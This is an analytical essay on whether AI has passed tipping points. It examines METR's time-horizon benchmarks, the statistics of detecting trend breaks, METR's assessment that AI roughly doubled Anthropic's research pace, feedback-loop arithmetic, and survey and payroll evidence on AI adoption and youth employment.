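METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks to the ones that had become too easy for models, as well as open-ended work that calls for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the open-ended tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers found none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

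These results show that models' judgement lags behind their coding, but not whether it is improving faster than it used to. Finding out would require testing models released over several years on the same tasks. Until that is done, WeirdML V2 is one of the few checks on whether the speed-up of 2024 extended beyond the skills that developers trained for. It is a poor check because its tasks also involve programming.

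Evidence from real work suggests that the benchmark figures are too high. Hong reports that Epoch gave six models, including the two at the top of its index, tasks from its own staff's work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons estimated from benchmarks with data OpenAI and Google published on their internal use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

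A large gap in level between benchmarks and real work does not by itself undermine the trend. METR has always said that its tasks are tidier than real jobs, and it found similar exponential growth in other fields that started from very different levels. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the benchmarks implied. Four months of data from one company are too little to establish this. If the gap does keep widening, though, the 2024 break will have been mainly in test performance, and a headquarters that buys models for staff work should expect slower gains than the benchmarks suggest.

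### How long a break takes to detect

METR warned in May 2026 that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. When a model fails only a few of the long tasks, a handful of lucky results can change the estimate substantially. The interval around the estimate for Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours, covers more than a year of progress if horizons double every four months. The test therefore could not have distinguished a model half a year ahead of the trend from one half a year behind it.

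Adding new tasks solves that problem but changes the measure. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, partly because developers had withdrawn some of the others. Most of the new figures were within the old margins, so the change had little effect that time. Scores on Epoch's index also shift, because every new result can alter the estimated difficulty of a test. Gemini 3 Pro was two points ahead of GPT-5.2 in the data Epoch used for its April 2024 estimate, but behind it by September 2026. Shifts of a point or two are too small to threaten a finding that has built up over two years, but they are as large as the gap between Opus 4.7's actual and expected scores.

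Ho and colleagues tested how quickly their method would detect a break. They simulated models whose capability grew steadily and then suddenly grew twice as fast, generated benchmark scores for them with realistic noise, and looked for the change in growth rate. The method usually detected the faster growth two to three months after it began. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half the normal level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long. Detection was also slower when growth accelerated in only a quarter of the models, as might happen if one laboratory pulled ahead.

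The method also raised many false alarms. When Ho and colleagues simulated steady progress with no break, it still reported a break 38% of the time on average, and up to 54% in the worst conditions. Suppose a planner thinks there is a 10% chance that the pace has doubled this year, and the method reports a doubling. Even if the method never misses a real doubling, the chance that this one is real rises only to about 23%. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using the method to decide what to investigate, alongside other evidence.

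The delay is longer in practice than in the simulation, because a developer may have used a model internally for months before researchers can test it. METR's evaluations then take at least one or two weeks each, and it skips some important models. As of 8 May 2026, its list of horizons included neither Opus 4.7 nor GPT-5.5, both released in April. A planner who relied on published benchmarks would have learned of the 2024 break between one and two years after it began. METR suggested in March 2025 that horizons might have started to double faster. That was about eleven months after the date Epoch now gives for the change, and Epoch's estimate of that date used data up to December 2025.

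## Whether AI is now speeding up its own development

AI is probably speeding up AI research, at least at Anthropic, where outside evaluators studied the company's internal data for eleven weeks in 2026. The size of the speedup is uncertain, and whether it will keep growing by itself is even more uncertain.

The claim that AI is speeding up its own development is the most likely of the tipping-point claims to meet the strict definition, because it involves a feedback loop in which better models do more of the research and more research produces better models. The faster pace since 2024 roughly coincided with a new training method, and the gains from a training method can run out. If AI's own work keeps the pace up, however, each round of progress helps to bring about the next.

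### When the feedback is strong enough

Suppose AI progress is now twice as fast as it was before AI contributed much to research. Progress that used to take a year would then take six months, and if the pace stayed there, the progress that used to take four years would take two.

Now suppose that each old-rate year of progress also makes research 25% faster. The pace goes from 2 to 2.5, then to 3.125 and 3.91, and the same four old-rate years take:

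1/2 + 1/2.5 + 1/3.125 + 1/3.91 ≈ 1.5 years

Each term is four fifths of the one before, so the series never adds up to more than 2.5 years. Without any limits, all later progress would fit into that time. Chips, electricity and the time that experiments take would limit progress long before then, but the sum shows how much even a modest feedback could shorten development.

| Progress, in old-rate years | Pace stays at 2 | Pace rises by 25% each time | Pace rises by 0.5 each time |
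|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0 years | 1.5 years | 1.5 years |
| 10 | 5.0 years | 2.2 years | 2.7 years |
| 20 | 10.0 years | 2.5 years | 3.8 years |
| 100 | 50.0 years | 2.5 years | 6.8 years |

The last column shows a weaker feedback, in which each old-rate year adds a fixed amount to the pace instead of a fixed percentage. This process grows roughly exponentially and never reaches a singularity. Over the first four old-rate years, though, it is almost indistinguishable from the process that does reach one, so even excellent early data might not show which is under way.

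Whether the pace keeps rising depends on two opposing effects. Progress increases a company's available research effort, because its models can do more of the work, but it also uses up the easy ideas, so the next step needs more effort than the last. If a year's worth of progress at the old rate raises the available effort by 50% and the effort needed by 20%, the pace rises by 25% (1.5 ÷ 1.2). If it raises the effort needed by 60% instead, the pace falls by about 6% (1.5 ÷ 1.6). The tipping point lies where the two effects are equal. Below that point, AI can still speed up research a good deal, but the pace does not keep rising by itself.

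A company whose progress has doubled could therefore be on either side of the line.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power for training, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free access to its models, which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

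METR saw more than outsiders usually do. Its own list of the material, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), includes benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. But *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

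Anthropic could also redact anything that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose where they depended on redacted evidence. Readers still have to take much on trust, and METR cautions that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

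METR concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year before. METR's claim is narrower because it covers only well-specified tasks, and much research is badly specified. Newsroom America gives the example of choosing a new research direction, where success is slow to confirm, which makes it hard to train a model to do it well. The models also failed to design useful tests for METR, which suggests the same weakness.

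The main published measurement is the slope of the AECI, Anthropic's version of the capability index. Bot Mutiny reports that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. The result also depends on a few recent models that the public has not seen. Mowshowitz notes that an earlier estimate, without the newest internal models, was about 1.7.

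With models from all developers included, the figure falls to 1.4. METR offers two explanations: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. A third could be that Anthropic was catching up with rivals, which Epoch's public scores also suggest. None of these explanations means that Anthropic's acceleration isn't real, but 1.4 may be the better figure for predicting the best model an adversary might have in 2028.

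METR also guessed that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but called that judgement substantially uncertain. Its reasons for the figure are redacted. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling in the multiplicative sense, AI alone multiplies the pace by 2^0.8, or about 1.7. The same share of a 1.4-fold speed-up gives only about 1.3. METR thinks other factors influenced the first part of the acceleration, in late 2025, so the argument that AI is speeding up its own development rests mostly on what has happened since.

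### How fast the researchers would have to work

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains why AI must have much more than doubled the speed of Anthropic's researchers if it has doubled the company's overall pace. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

Models improve partly because developers train them with more computing power and partly because researchers find better algorithms and designs. AI researchers speed up only the second part, which can stand here under the name of software. If software supplied a share f of progress at the old pace, and software progress now runs s times as fast, then:

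overall pace = f × s + (1 − f)

Doubling the overall pace of progress requires software progress to be three times as fast if software accounts for half of the total, or 2.5 times as fast if it accounts for two thirds. Cotra gives a range of 2.5 to 3, which she widens to 2 to 3 because nobody knows exactly how large the speed-up is or how much of it AI caused.

Software progress needs people to think of ideas and computing power to test them. Cotra models this with the Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula from economics, and treats the two as about equally important. If the computing power for experiments grows no faster than before, software progress speeds up by the square root of the speed-up in labour, so tripling the pace of progress takes nine times the labour.

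| Speed-up of researchers' labour | Speed-up of software progress | Overall pace if software supplied half of progress | Overall pace if it supplied two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 9 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| 12 | 3.5 | 2.2 | 2.6 |

By this reasoning, doubling the pace requires labour to be four to nine times as fast. Cotra raises her estimate to about ten, because a company that has moved faster for several months has also used up easy ideas faster. A tenfold speed-up here means that every researcher does everything ten times as fast, including thinking and reading, which is worth much more than having ten times as many researchers.

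Anthropic's staff do report gains of this size. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that in February they said Claude Opus 4.6 made them twice as productive at the median. For Mythos, the average was four times. Cotra writes that informal reports had reached about twelve times by November.

There are good reasons to doubt such reports. Todd points out that the survey was informal and that heavy users of AI were more likely to answer it. He also cites an earlier METR study in which software engineers greatly overestimated how much AI had helped them. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, estimated the real speed-up from Mythos at about 1.6 times. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that a true fourfold speed-up would make Anthropic indifferent between keeping its AI tools and losing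 them but having every technical employee do four hours of work in one. The essay calls that very unlikely.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and criticised the staff survey for its small sample, framing and coarse questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR concluded that the survey was little evidence about the level of risk in either direction.

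Experiments that measure productivity have problems too. In METR's studies, developers do some of their tasks with AI and others without it, and METR compares the results. METR (2026) found that by February 2026, between 30% and 50% of the developers were holding back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. AI presumably helps most on those tasks, so the study probably understates the gain, and it may miss the keenest users altogether. The true gain seems likely to lie between the survey and experimental estimates, which are far apart.

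Counting code does little to narrow the uncertainty about how much AI is speeding up its own development. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls its eightfold rise in code per engineer "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". When code takes less effort to produce, people ask for programs they would never have bothered to write, and these are presumably less valuable than the ones they wrote before. A researcher may also spend most of the week waiting for an experiment to finish, in which case faster coding saves little time.

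Tom's Hardware lists two more of Anthropic's measures. In May 2026 Claude succeeded at 76% of the hardest and vaguest coding tasks, up 50 percentage points from six months earlier. Anthropic also asks each new model to make some training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast in April 2026. Both results show rapid improvement at parts of a researcher's job. But most speedups like those in the second test evidently do not carry over to full-scale training, because Anthropic's progress would then have far more than doubled.

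Cotra finds it striking that the twelvefold reports come so close to her estimate of ten. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because other assumptions could easily have given her four or twenty, and staff reports have tended to be too high. For Mythos, the staff's figure was 2.5 times Greenblatt's. If staff now overestimate by the same factor, the true figure is about five, and the formulas above give an overall pace of roughly 1.6 to 1.8. That would still be a large effect and within METR's range.

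It would also be a surprise to the sceptics. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for 2026.

### One jump or a growing loop

Even if Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025, part of the gain could be a one-time jump. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests this for Mythos Preview because of the model's size. If it took an unusual amount of computing power, progress should slow in later models as the computing power used returns to its trend, though perhaps not all the way to the old pace.

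METR's assessment weakens the argument from computing power. Lorica reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's progress to speed up. But this may not rule out a jump in compute. dprkay wonders whether METR means only that training compute has not been doubling any faster than before. In that case, Mythos Preview could be on the old compute trend and Opus 4.7 below it.

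Mowshowitz concedes that, from the public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and had the same pace before and after. That argument no longer works when the unreleased models are included. The best fit may combine a jump with faster progress afterwards, as dprkay's does. Assuming Mythos took ten weeks to affect the company's research, dprkay's line after the jump is about 1.7 times as steep as the line before it.

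Researchers need time to learn a new tool, and the models they build with it take months to train, so a tool speeds up progress only after a delay. A model that first existed in 2026 can't have caused an acceleration that began in late 2025. If AI caused most of the acceleration from the beginning, it would have to be Opus 4.5 or something earlier. dprkay guesses that the pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and has only recently reached twice the old one, which would be a sign of a growing feedback loop.

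Hiring is another possible cause. Two of the eleven Anthropic researchers METR quotes mentioned it, and one of those two thought it was the most important factor. The published version identifies a third researcher's preferred explanation only as a "non-AI factor".

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the widely read scenario *AI 2027*, thinks AI is increasingly speeding up its own development. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) assumes that METR's doubling and 80% guess are correct, and concludes that AI is now multiplying the pace of AI development by 1.7, five months earlier than in the scenario. Less than three months before the update, the chance of such a speed-up by November was below 4% in even the most aggressive version of the group's forecasting model.

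They now expect what they call a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. It is roughly the point at which a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up its AI. They reached the date by several routes:

| Method | Predicted arrival |
|---|---|
| Their full model, adjusted to match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
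| A straight line through recent gains in "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extending staff reports of their own productivity | Mid-2028 |

These methods are less independent than they look in a table. Lifland and colleagues say that METR's report influenced them more than anything else, and the last two methods use Anthropic's own data. The third extends a graph in which Anthropic sorts its research tasks by how far AI has automated them. Mowshowitz reports that Benjamin Todd did the same and projected that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027. Extending such a graph is risky because AI is likely to take over the hardest tasks last, so a share that rises steadily to 80% may then rise much more slowly.

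Most of these forecasts don't depend on a growing feedback loop. The straight-line extrapolation of research taste, for example, assumes only that progress continues at its recent pace, so a reader who rejects the feedback loop could still accept the forecast date.

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) considers METR's findings strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. He divides the feedback loop into three stages and examines what the findings imply for each.

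More capable models have to provide more research labour. He has changed his mind most on this point, because a moderate rise in capability recently brought a large rise in labour.

The extra labour then has to produce more research, even though computing power for experiments has not grown any faster. Some economists hold that the scarcer input sets the pace, so extra labour would achieve very little. Davidson thinks a doubled pace rules out the strong form of this view, but computing power could still become the bottleneck later, which he always considered more plausible. Cotra's square-root formula excludes such a bottleneck by assumption, because it lets labour replace computing power without limit, though less and less efficiently. Some algorithms may also show a benefit only in very large training runs, which need a lot of computing power however skilled the labour is.

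Finally, the research has to produce better models. Davidson sees slight grounds for optimism about how strongly it does so, since part of the recent speed-up came from progress being easier than expected, as with reinforcement learning. If AI did not cause most of the speed-up, this stage must have been more powerful than it seemed, because something made progress faster.

He concludes that it "could go either way". METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot check how thoroughly METR examined computing power. Money could also become a limit. By dprkay's reading of an OpenAI graph, the tenth of the company's researchers who used AI most each used at least $7,500 worth a day by mid-August 2026, about twice as much as five weeks before. Even if the real cost is a tenth of the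 list price, OpenAI could afford only a few more doublings.

The next two years of index scores should settle some of this. METR's newer trend line rises by about 29 points a year, which makes the old pace about 15. If the doubling is real, Anthropic's future models might gain:

| What happens next | Points gained after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| The pace returns to the old one | 15 | 30 |
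| The pace stays doubled | 30 | 60 |
| The pace rises by 25% with each old-rate year | 35 | 108 |

A return to the old pace would be visible within months. A growing feedback loop would be only about five points above a steady doubling after one year, slightly more than the usual scatter of models around their trend, but nearly fifty points above it after two. Planners would most want to have acted before that second year, so it is worth looking for earlier evidence.

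Comparing models of the same size would remove the effect of moving up a tier. Recent Opus models have been gaining about 35 points a year, while the larger Mythos models have been gaining 27 to 29. These rates cannot both continue for long, dprkay points out, because Opus would overtake Mythos. If Opus slows down, it was probably catching up by learning from Mythos's outputs. If Mythos speeds up instead, a growing feedback loop in AI development becomes more likely.

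Another early sign would come from measuring AI's own contribution in the same way at two dates. Lifland and colleagues tried out a version of their model in which AI multiplied the pace by 1.2 in May 2026 and 1.7 in November, a rise of about 40% in half a year. A company working at twice the old pace would make a year of old-rate progress in that time, so the 25% in the worked example would be too low. But both numbers are uncertain, and a May figure of 1.5 would lower the rise to 13%. METR could reduce the uncertainty by repeating its assessment, and other developers could help by opening their data to a similar one. These developers have similar tools, so if AI is driving the acceleration, their models should also start improving faster before long.

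### Anthropic's warning line

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safety measures to its models' abilities, has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra summarises the version in force since July 2026. Under that version, Anthropic reaches the threshold if it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and if AI's work on AI research is a plausible cause, as opposed to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

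Benzinga (2026) reported that in August Anthropic described its research as significantly faster with AI but not yet twice as fast. The company had become less confident of this because its most concrete tests were "saturating", meaning that the models did so well that the tests could no longer measure improvement.

The private version of the same report gave a central estimate of just under 2, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought this figure was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two". That criticism is fair, because even the later estimate has an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, which makes the difference between 1.97 and 2 meaningless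 in practice.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low. It also considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR had raised a related concern in its review of the February report, saying that the report's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research well before automating all of it.

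In early November, in a filing ahead of a share sale, Anthropic stated that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Based on METR's findings and the policy, Cotra thinks it already has. The policy's wording supports her view, since it requires only a plausible cause and allows the company to count expected as well as observed progress. Someone who prefers the figure of 1.4 from all developers' models could reasonably disagree.

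A company chose the factor of two as a milestone, and crossing it would not show that AI development had passed a tipping point. The feedback becomes self-sustaining when extra research effort starts to outpace the growing difficulty of research, which could happen at a factor of 1.3 or fail to happen at a factor of 3. The threshold is still useful because it forces a decision at a stated level.

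It is also unclear how hard the change would be to reverse. A laboratory can stop a training run, and if its researchers stopped using AI tools, it should lose much of the extra speed. Competition makes that unlikely. Anthropic argued in mid-2026 that a halt by one company would change who leads but achieve nothing beyond that, and a government that relies on one of the leaders for its defence may well agree.

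## Whether adoption has become self-sustaining

People and firms are adopting AI quickly, but there is little evidence that adoption has passed a point beyond which it would continue by itself and be hard to reverse. Most figures that seem to show such a point count anyone who has used a chatbot, and do not measure how many firms could no longer work without AI.

### How products spread

In 1969 the American marketing scholar Frank Bass published a formula for the spread of new products. In his model some people adopt a product on their own initiative and others copy those who already have it. If y is the share of eventual users who have adopted so far, then:

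new adoption per year = (p + q × y) × (1 − y)

Here p is the innovation rate and q the imitation rate. With p at 0.01 and q at 0.4, adoption starts at one percentage point a year. About 14% of eventual users have the product after five years and 92% after fifteen. Growth is fastest in between:

time of the peak = ln(q ÷ p) ÷ (p + q) = ln(40) ÷ 0.41 ≈ 9 years

share at the peak = (q − p) ÷ 2q = 0.39 ÷ 0.8 ≈ 49%

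In the model, imitation creates feedback because each user brings in others, but the adoption curve has no threshold. New adoption is above zero at every level short of 100%, so a product that has reached 2% of its eventual users will reach the rest as surely as one that has reached 40%. Halving the imitation rate delays the peak to about fourteen years, but adoption still continues. The model also assumes that nobody gives a product up, so it can't be used to test whether adoption is reversible. An S-curve in AI use is therefore not evidence of a tipping point.

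Network effects would create a tipping point. Suppose a shared tool costs a firm $30 a month and is worth $100 multiplied by the share of its trading partners who also use it. If that share is below 30%, users lose money and drop the tool, while above 30% the remaining firms gain by joining. Chatbots mostly don't work like this, since a lawyer can get a contract summarised whether or not anyone else uses one, but agents that deal with other firms' agents might.

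Competition can also create a threshold. A firm may lose nothing by ignoring AI while its rivals ignore it too, but it may have to adopt AI once enough of them have used it to cut their prices.

Reorganisation matters mainly because it makes adoption expensive to reverse. Suppose a firm spends $100,000 rebuilding its accounts department around AI and would have to spend the same again to restore the old arrangement. If the price of AI then rises until the new arrangement costs $10,000 a year more than the old one, going back would take ten years to pay for itself. The firm will probably keep using AI at a price that would deter it from adopting AI today, which is the same kind of hysteresis seen in Lake Veluwe.

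### What the surveys count

At the start of 2026, a little over three years after ChatGPT's public release, 67% of French firms with 20 or more employees used generative AI, according to Genre and Parpais (2026) of the Banque de France. In the Bass example, adoption would have reached only about 7% in the same time.

The figure comes from about 7,000 firms in sectors that make up roughly half of the French economy. Most users described their use as experimental or limited, and Genre and Parpais found that many had simply taken up general-purpose tools for sales and administration. Only about a third of the firms had adopted older, predictive AI, which needs well-organised data and more technical skill. That difference suggests that generative AI spread so fast largely because it is so easy to start using.

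Only 31% of the firms that used generative AI had seen productivity gains, or about one in five of all firms. 38% of firms named a lack of use cases as the main obstacle to using AI more. That would be surprising if adoption had become self-sustaining, though managers may fail to see uses that exist.

Estimates of AI adoption in Canada depend on whether surveys ask workers or businesses. Statistics Canada's *Workplace artificial intelligence use* (2026) reports that the share of workers using generative AI rose from 17% in September 2024 to 30% in July 2025. But *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (Mehdi and Frenette, 2026) reports that only 12% of businesses said they used AI to produce goods or deliver services in 2024–25, up from 6% a year earlier. Large firms employ more people than small ones, which explains some of the gap. Some of it is probably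 due to employees using chatbots for their own work without the firm changing how it produces things.

Canadian use is also concentrated. Professional and technical services, education, and finance and property employed a quarter of all workers but accounted for half of generative AI users, so people in those industries were almost three times as likely as others to use it. Among workers with a degree, 37% had used it in the previous twelve months, compared with 7% of those with no more than a high school diploma. Further growth will increasingly have to come from jobs where AI has so far been less useful, and growth among office workers is a poor guide to how fast it will be.

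Another weakness of a question about the previous twelve months is that someone who tried a chatbot in January and gave up in February still counts as a user in December. Total use can also rise while many people quit, if more people start. To measure abandonment, a statistics office would have to go back to the same people or firms and ask whether they had stopped.

Surveys like these provide even less information about work that people delegate to agents. The Anthropic Economic Index comes closest to measuring it, by sorting requests to Claude according to whether the AI does the task for the user or helps the user do it. Its first releases covered only the consumer application, but later ones include requests that companies' software sends directly to the model, where delegated work is more likely to appear. The index still does not count agents, since a person can hand over a whole task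 in an ordinary chat. Some OpenAI researchers' very heavy use of AI is a poor guide to other workplaces, because their employer makes the product and they are unusually good at using it.

### Whether it shows in employment

If AI had taken over a large part of the economy's work, employment should have changed by now. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the most detailed American evidence, using monthly records from the payroll company ADP. It follows a fixed set of firms that together employ between 3.5 and 5 million people, and ranks occupations by exposure, meaning how much of the work a language model could do.

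Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with the others. The gap was 15% a year earlier. There is no comparable gap among experienced workers in the same occupations, so a general slump in those occupations is a less likely explanation.

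Total employment still rose, by about 6% across the sample and by 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, so even a large change among them has little effect on the total.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used the Anthropic index to show that young people's employment fell in jobs where Claude mostly does tasks for people, but not in jobs where it mostly helps people do them. This is the study's best evidence that AI is a cause, because other explanations, such as high interest rates, would not obviously produce that pattern.

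Adjusting for education weakens the evidence most. The raw gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations is about 18 percentage points. Comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates halves it to 9, and also adjusting for interest rates and remote work reduces it to 8, which could be due to chance. Either something other than AI has hurt young graduates, or the education adjustment removes part of AI's real effect, since models are best at the kind of knowledge that universities teach. Trends in the exposed occupations also differed from those in less exposed ones before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive rather than causal.

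In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) examined 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. They think it is premature to blame AI, because jobs that AI can do are often jobs that people can do from home, which makes the effects of AI and remote work easy to confuse. The objection is reasonable, but remote work explains little of the ADP result. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues added Lambert and Schindler's own measure of remote work to their analysis, the 18-point gap shrank only to 15 points.

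*Generative AI*, a study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues published by the Banque de France in October 2026, looked at people joining and leaving jobs in France instead of the number employed. It combined administrative records of permanent contracts with the bank's survey of AI use. The main figures for people aged 21 to 29, taken from Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*, appear below with those from the other two countries.

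| Country and measure | Period | Most exposed jobs | Less exposed jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, employment at ages 22–25 | November 2022 to June 2026 | −11% | +10% |
| France, permanent hires at ages 21–29 | November 2022 to March 2026 | −28% | −7.5% |
| France, permanent contracts ending at ages 21–29 | November 2022 to March 2026 | −23% | −6% |
| Canada, employment at ages 15–29 | November 2022 to December 2025 | About +5% | No significant difference |

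The French hiring figure greatly overstates the effect on total employment. In an occupation with 100 young workers, where 20 join and 20 leave each year, a 28% fall in hires and a 23% fall in departures would mean that about 14 join and 15 leave, a net loss of one a year. Bergeaud and colleagues found no significant difference in total employment between firms that use AI intensively and other firms. Their comparison is valuable because it is based on actual AI use, whereas an exposure score shows only where AI could be used. It could still miss a shift from younger to older staff within a firm.

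Differences between the studies could explain much of the apparent disagreement between Canada and the United States. For Canada, Mehdi and Frenette used a household survey, which has far fewer young people in each occupation than a payroll company's records. Their most vulnerable group includes every occupation with above-median exposure that AI seems more likely to replace than to assist, so it combines shop assistants with software engineers. Their youngest age group also starts at 15. When they looked only at jobs that involve a lot of coding, they found stagnation among the under-30s and growth among people aged 30 to 49, which resembles the American pattern.

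Researchers at the Bank of Canada also found that unemployed people have had more trouble finding work in occupations highly exposed to AI, while the rate at which people lose or leave those jobs is about the same as elsewhere. The Logic, a Canadian business publication, reports that the gap in job-finding rates between the most and least exposed workers was 13.9 percentage points in 2025, up from 2.2 between 2015 and 2019. The pandemic fell between those two periods, and the researchers do not attribute the change to AI alone. MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* reports that a newer Statistics Canada study reached a more sceptical conclusion.

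AI has probably reduced the hiring of young people in some occupations, at least in the United States, though the size of the effect is still uncertain. None of the three countries shows the broad job losses one would expect if firms had generally handed their work over to AI.

### The speed of institutions

In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish between inventing new AI methods, building useful products and adopting them. They argue that adoption happens only as fast as people and organisations change their habits. Factories took decades to benefit much from electricity, because the large gains came only after owners had redesigned the buildings and the work around it. Where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine, regulation and caution slow adoption further.

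Narayanan and Kapoor also object to counting users. A survey in August 2024 found that about 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but they used it so little that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Use has grown a great deal since then, but the French survey still shows a gap between having used AI and relying on it.

The main reply is that agents need less reorganisation than electric motors did. Factory owners had to move their machines to suit the motor, whereas a capable agent could read a firm's existing documents, use its existing software and do much of the integration itself. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a version of this argument in his 2024 essay series "Situational Awareness". He expected AI to become a "drop-in remote worker" and thought its economic value might then jump, because firms that had not bothered to integrate weaker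 models could use the new one much as they would a new employee.

An AI agent that can work as an employee does not seem to have arrived, since no model met Epoch AI's standard for an employee when it tried them on its own staff's work. Even a better agent would not remove every delay, because somebody has to decide which records it may see and who is liable for its mistakes, and a hospital or a bank cannot leave those decisions to the agent. New companies have fewer old arrangements to change, though, and the rapid growth in one-person firms may mean that AI is spreading partly through new businesses rather than established organisations. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest for the institutions they mostly have in mind, which are large and regulated and include armed forces, some of the largest of all.

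### Gains that come late

The gains from a major technology often come well after the spending, a delay that the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call the productivity J-curve. Weak productivity figures therefore do not show that AI is failing.

Suppose a firm's 100 employees produce $10 million worth of services a year. For two years, the firm moves five of them off their normal work to redesign its procedures around AI. Annual output falls to $9.5 million with the same wage bill, so measured productivity drops by 5%. The new procedures are a valuable asset, but statisticians mostly don't count them as output. Once they are in place, the 100 employees produce $11 million a year, and the firm recovers the lost $1 million in the first year. A chart of its productivity dips and then rises above the starting point, roughly like the letter J.

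The J-curve can explain away almost any disappointing result unless there is a date by which gains should appear. French firms have roughly provided one by telling the Banque de France that they expected larger productivity gains within three years, along with a moderate fall in employment. If few of them report such gains by 2029, the J-curve will be a much weaker explanation. It also applies only to firms that are investing in redesigning their work. Occasionally using a chatbot to edit an email does not count as such an investment, and most French users had not gone far beyond experiments or limited use.

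### Whether firms could still go back

Civilian adoption does poorly on the first of the four tests for a tipping point. Nobody has identified a level of use beyond which adoption sustains itself, and a Bass curve with high rates fits the rapid growth so far as well as any other model does.

Adoption encourages some further adoption, as people copy colleagues and firms watch their rivals. But it is doubtful that this feedback could sustain adoption alone, given that governments are still promoting AI. The French Treasury argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, June 2026) that public authorities would need to support AI's adoption because France risked falling behind. Fear of falling behind can itself drive adoption, but the Treasury evidently didn't expect it to be enough. French firms also don't expect their selling prices to fall significantly over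 the next three years. If they are right, price cuts by rivals won't force firms to adopt AI, though firms may still compete on speed or quality.

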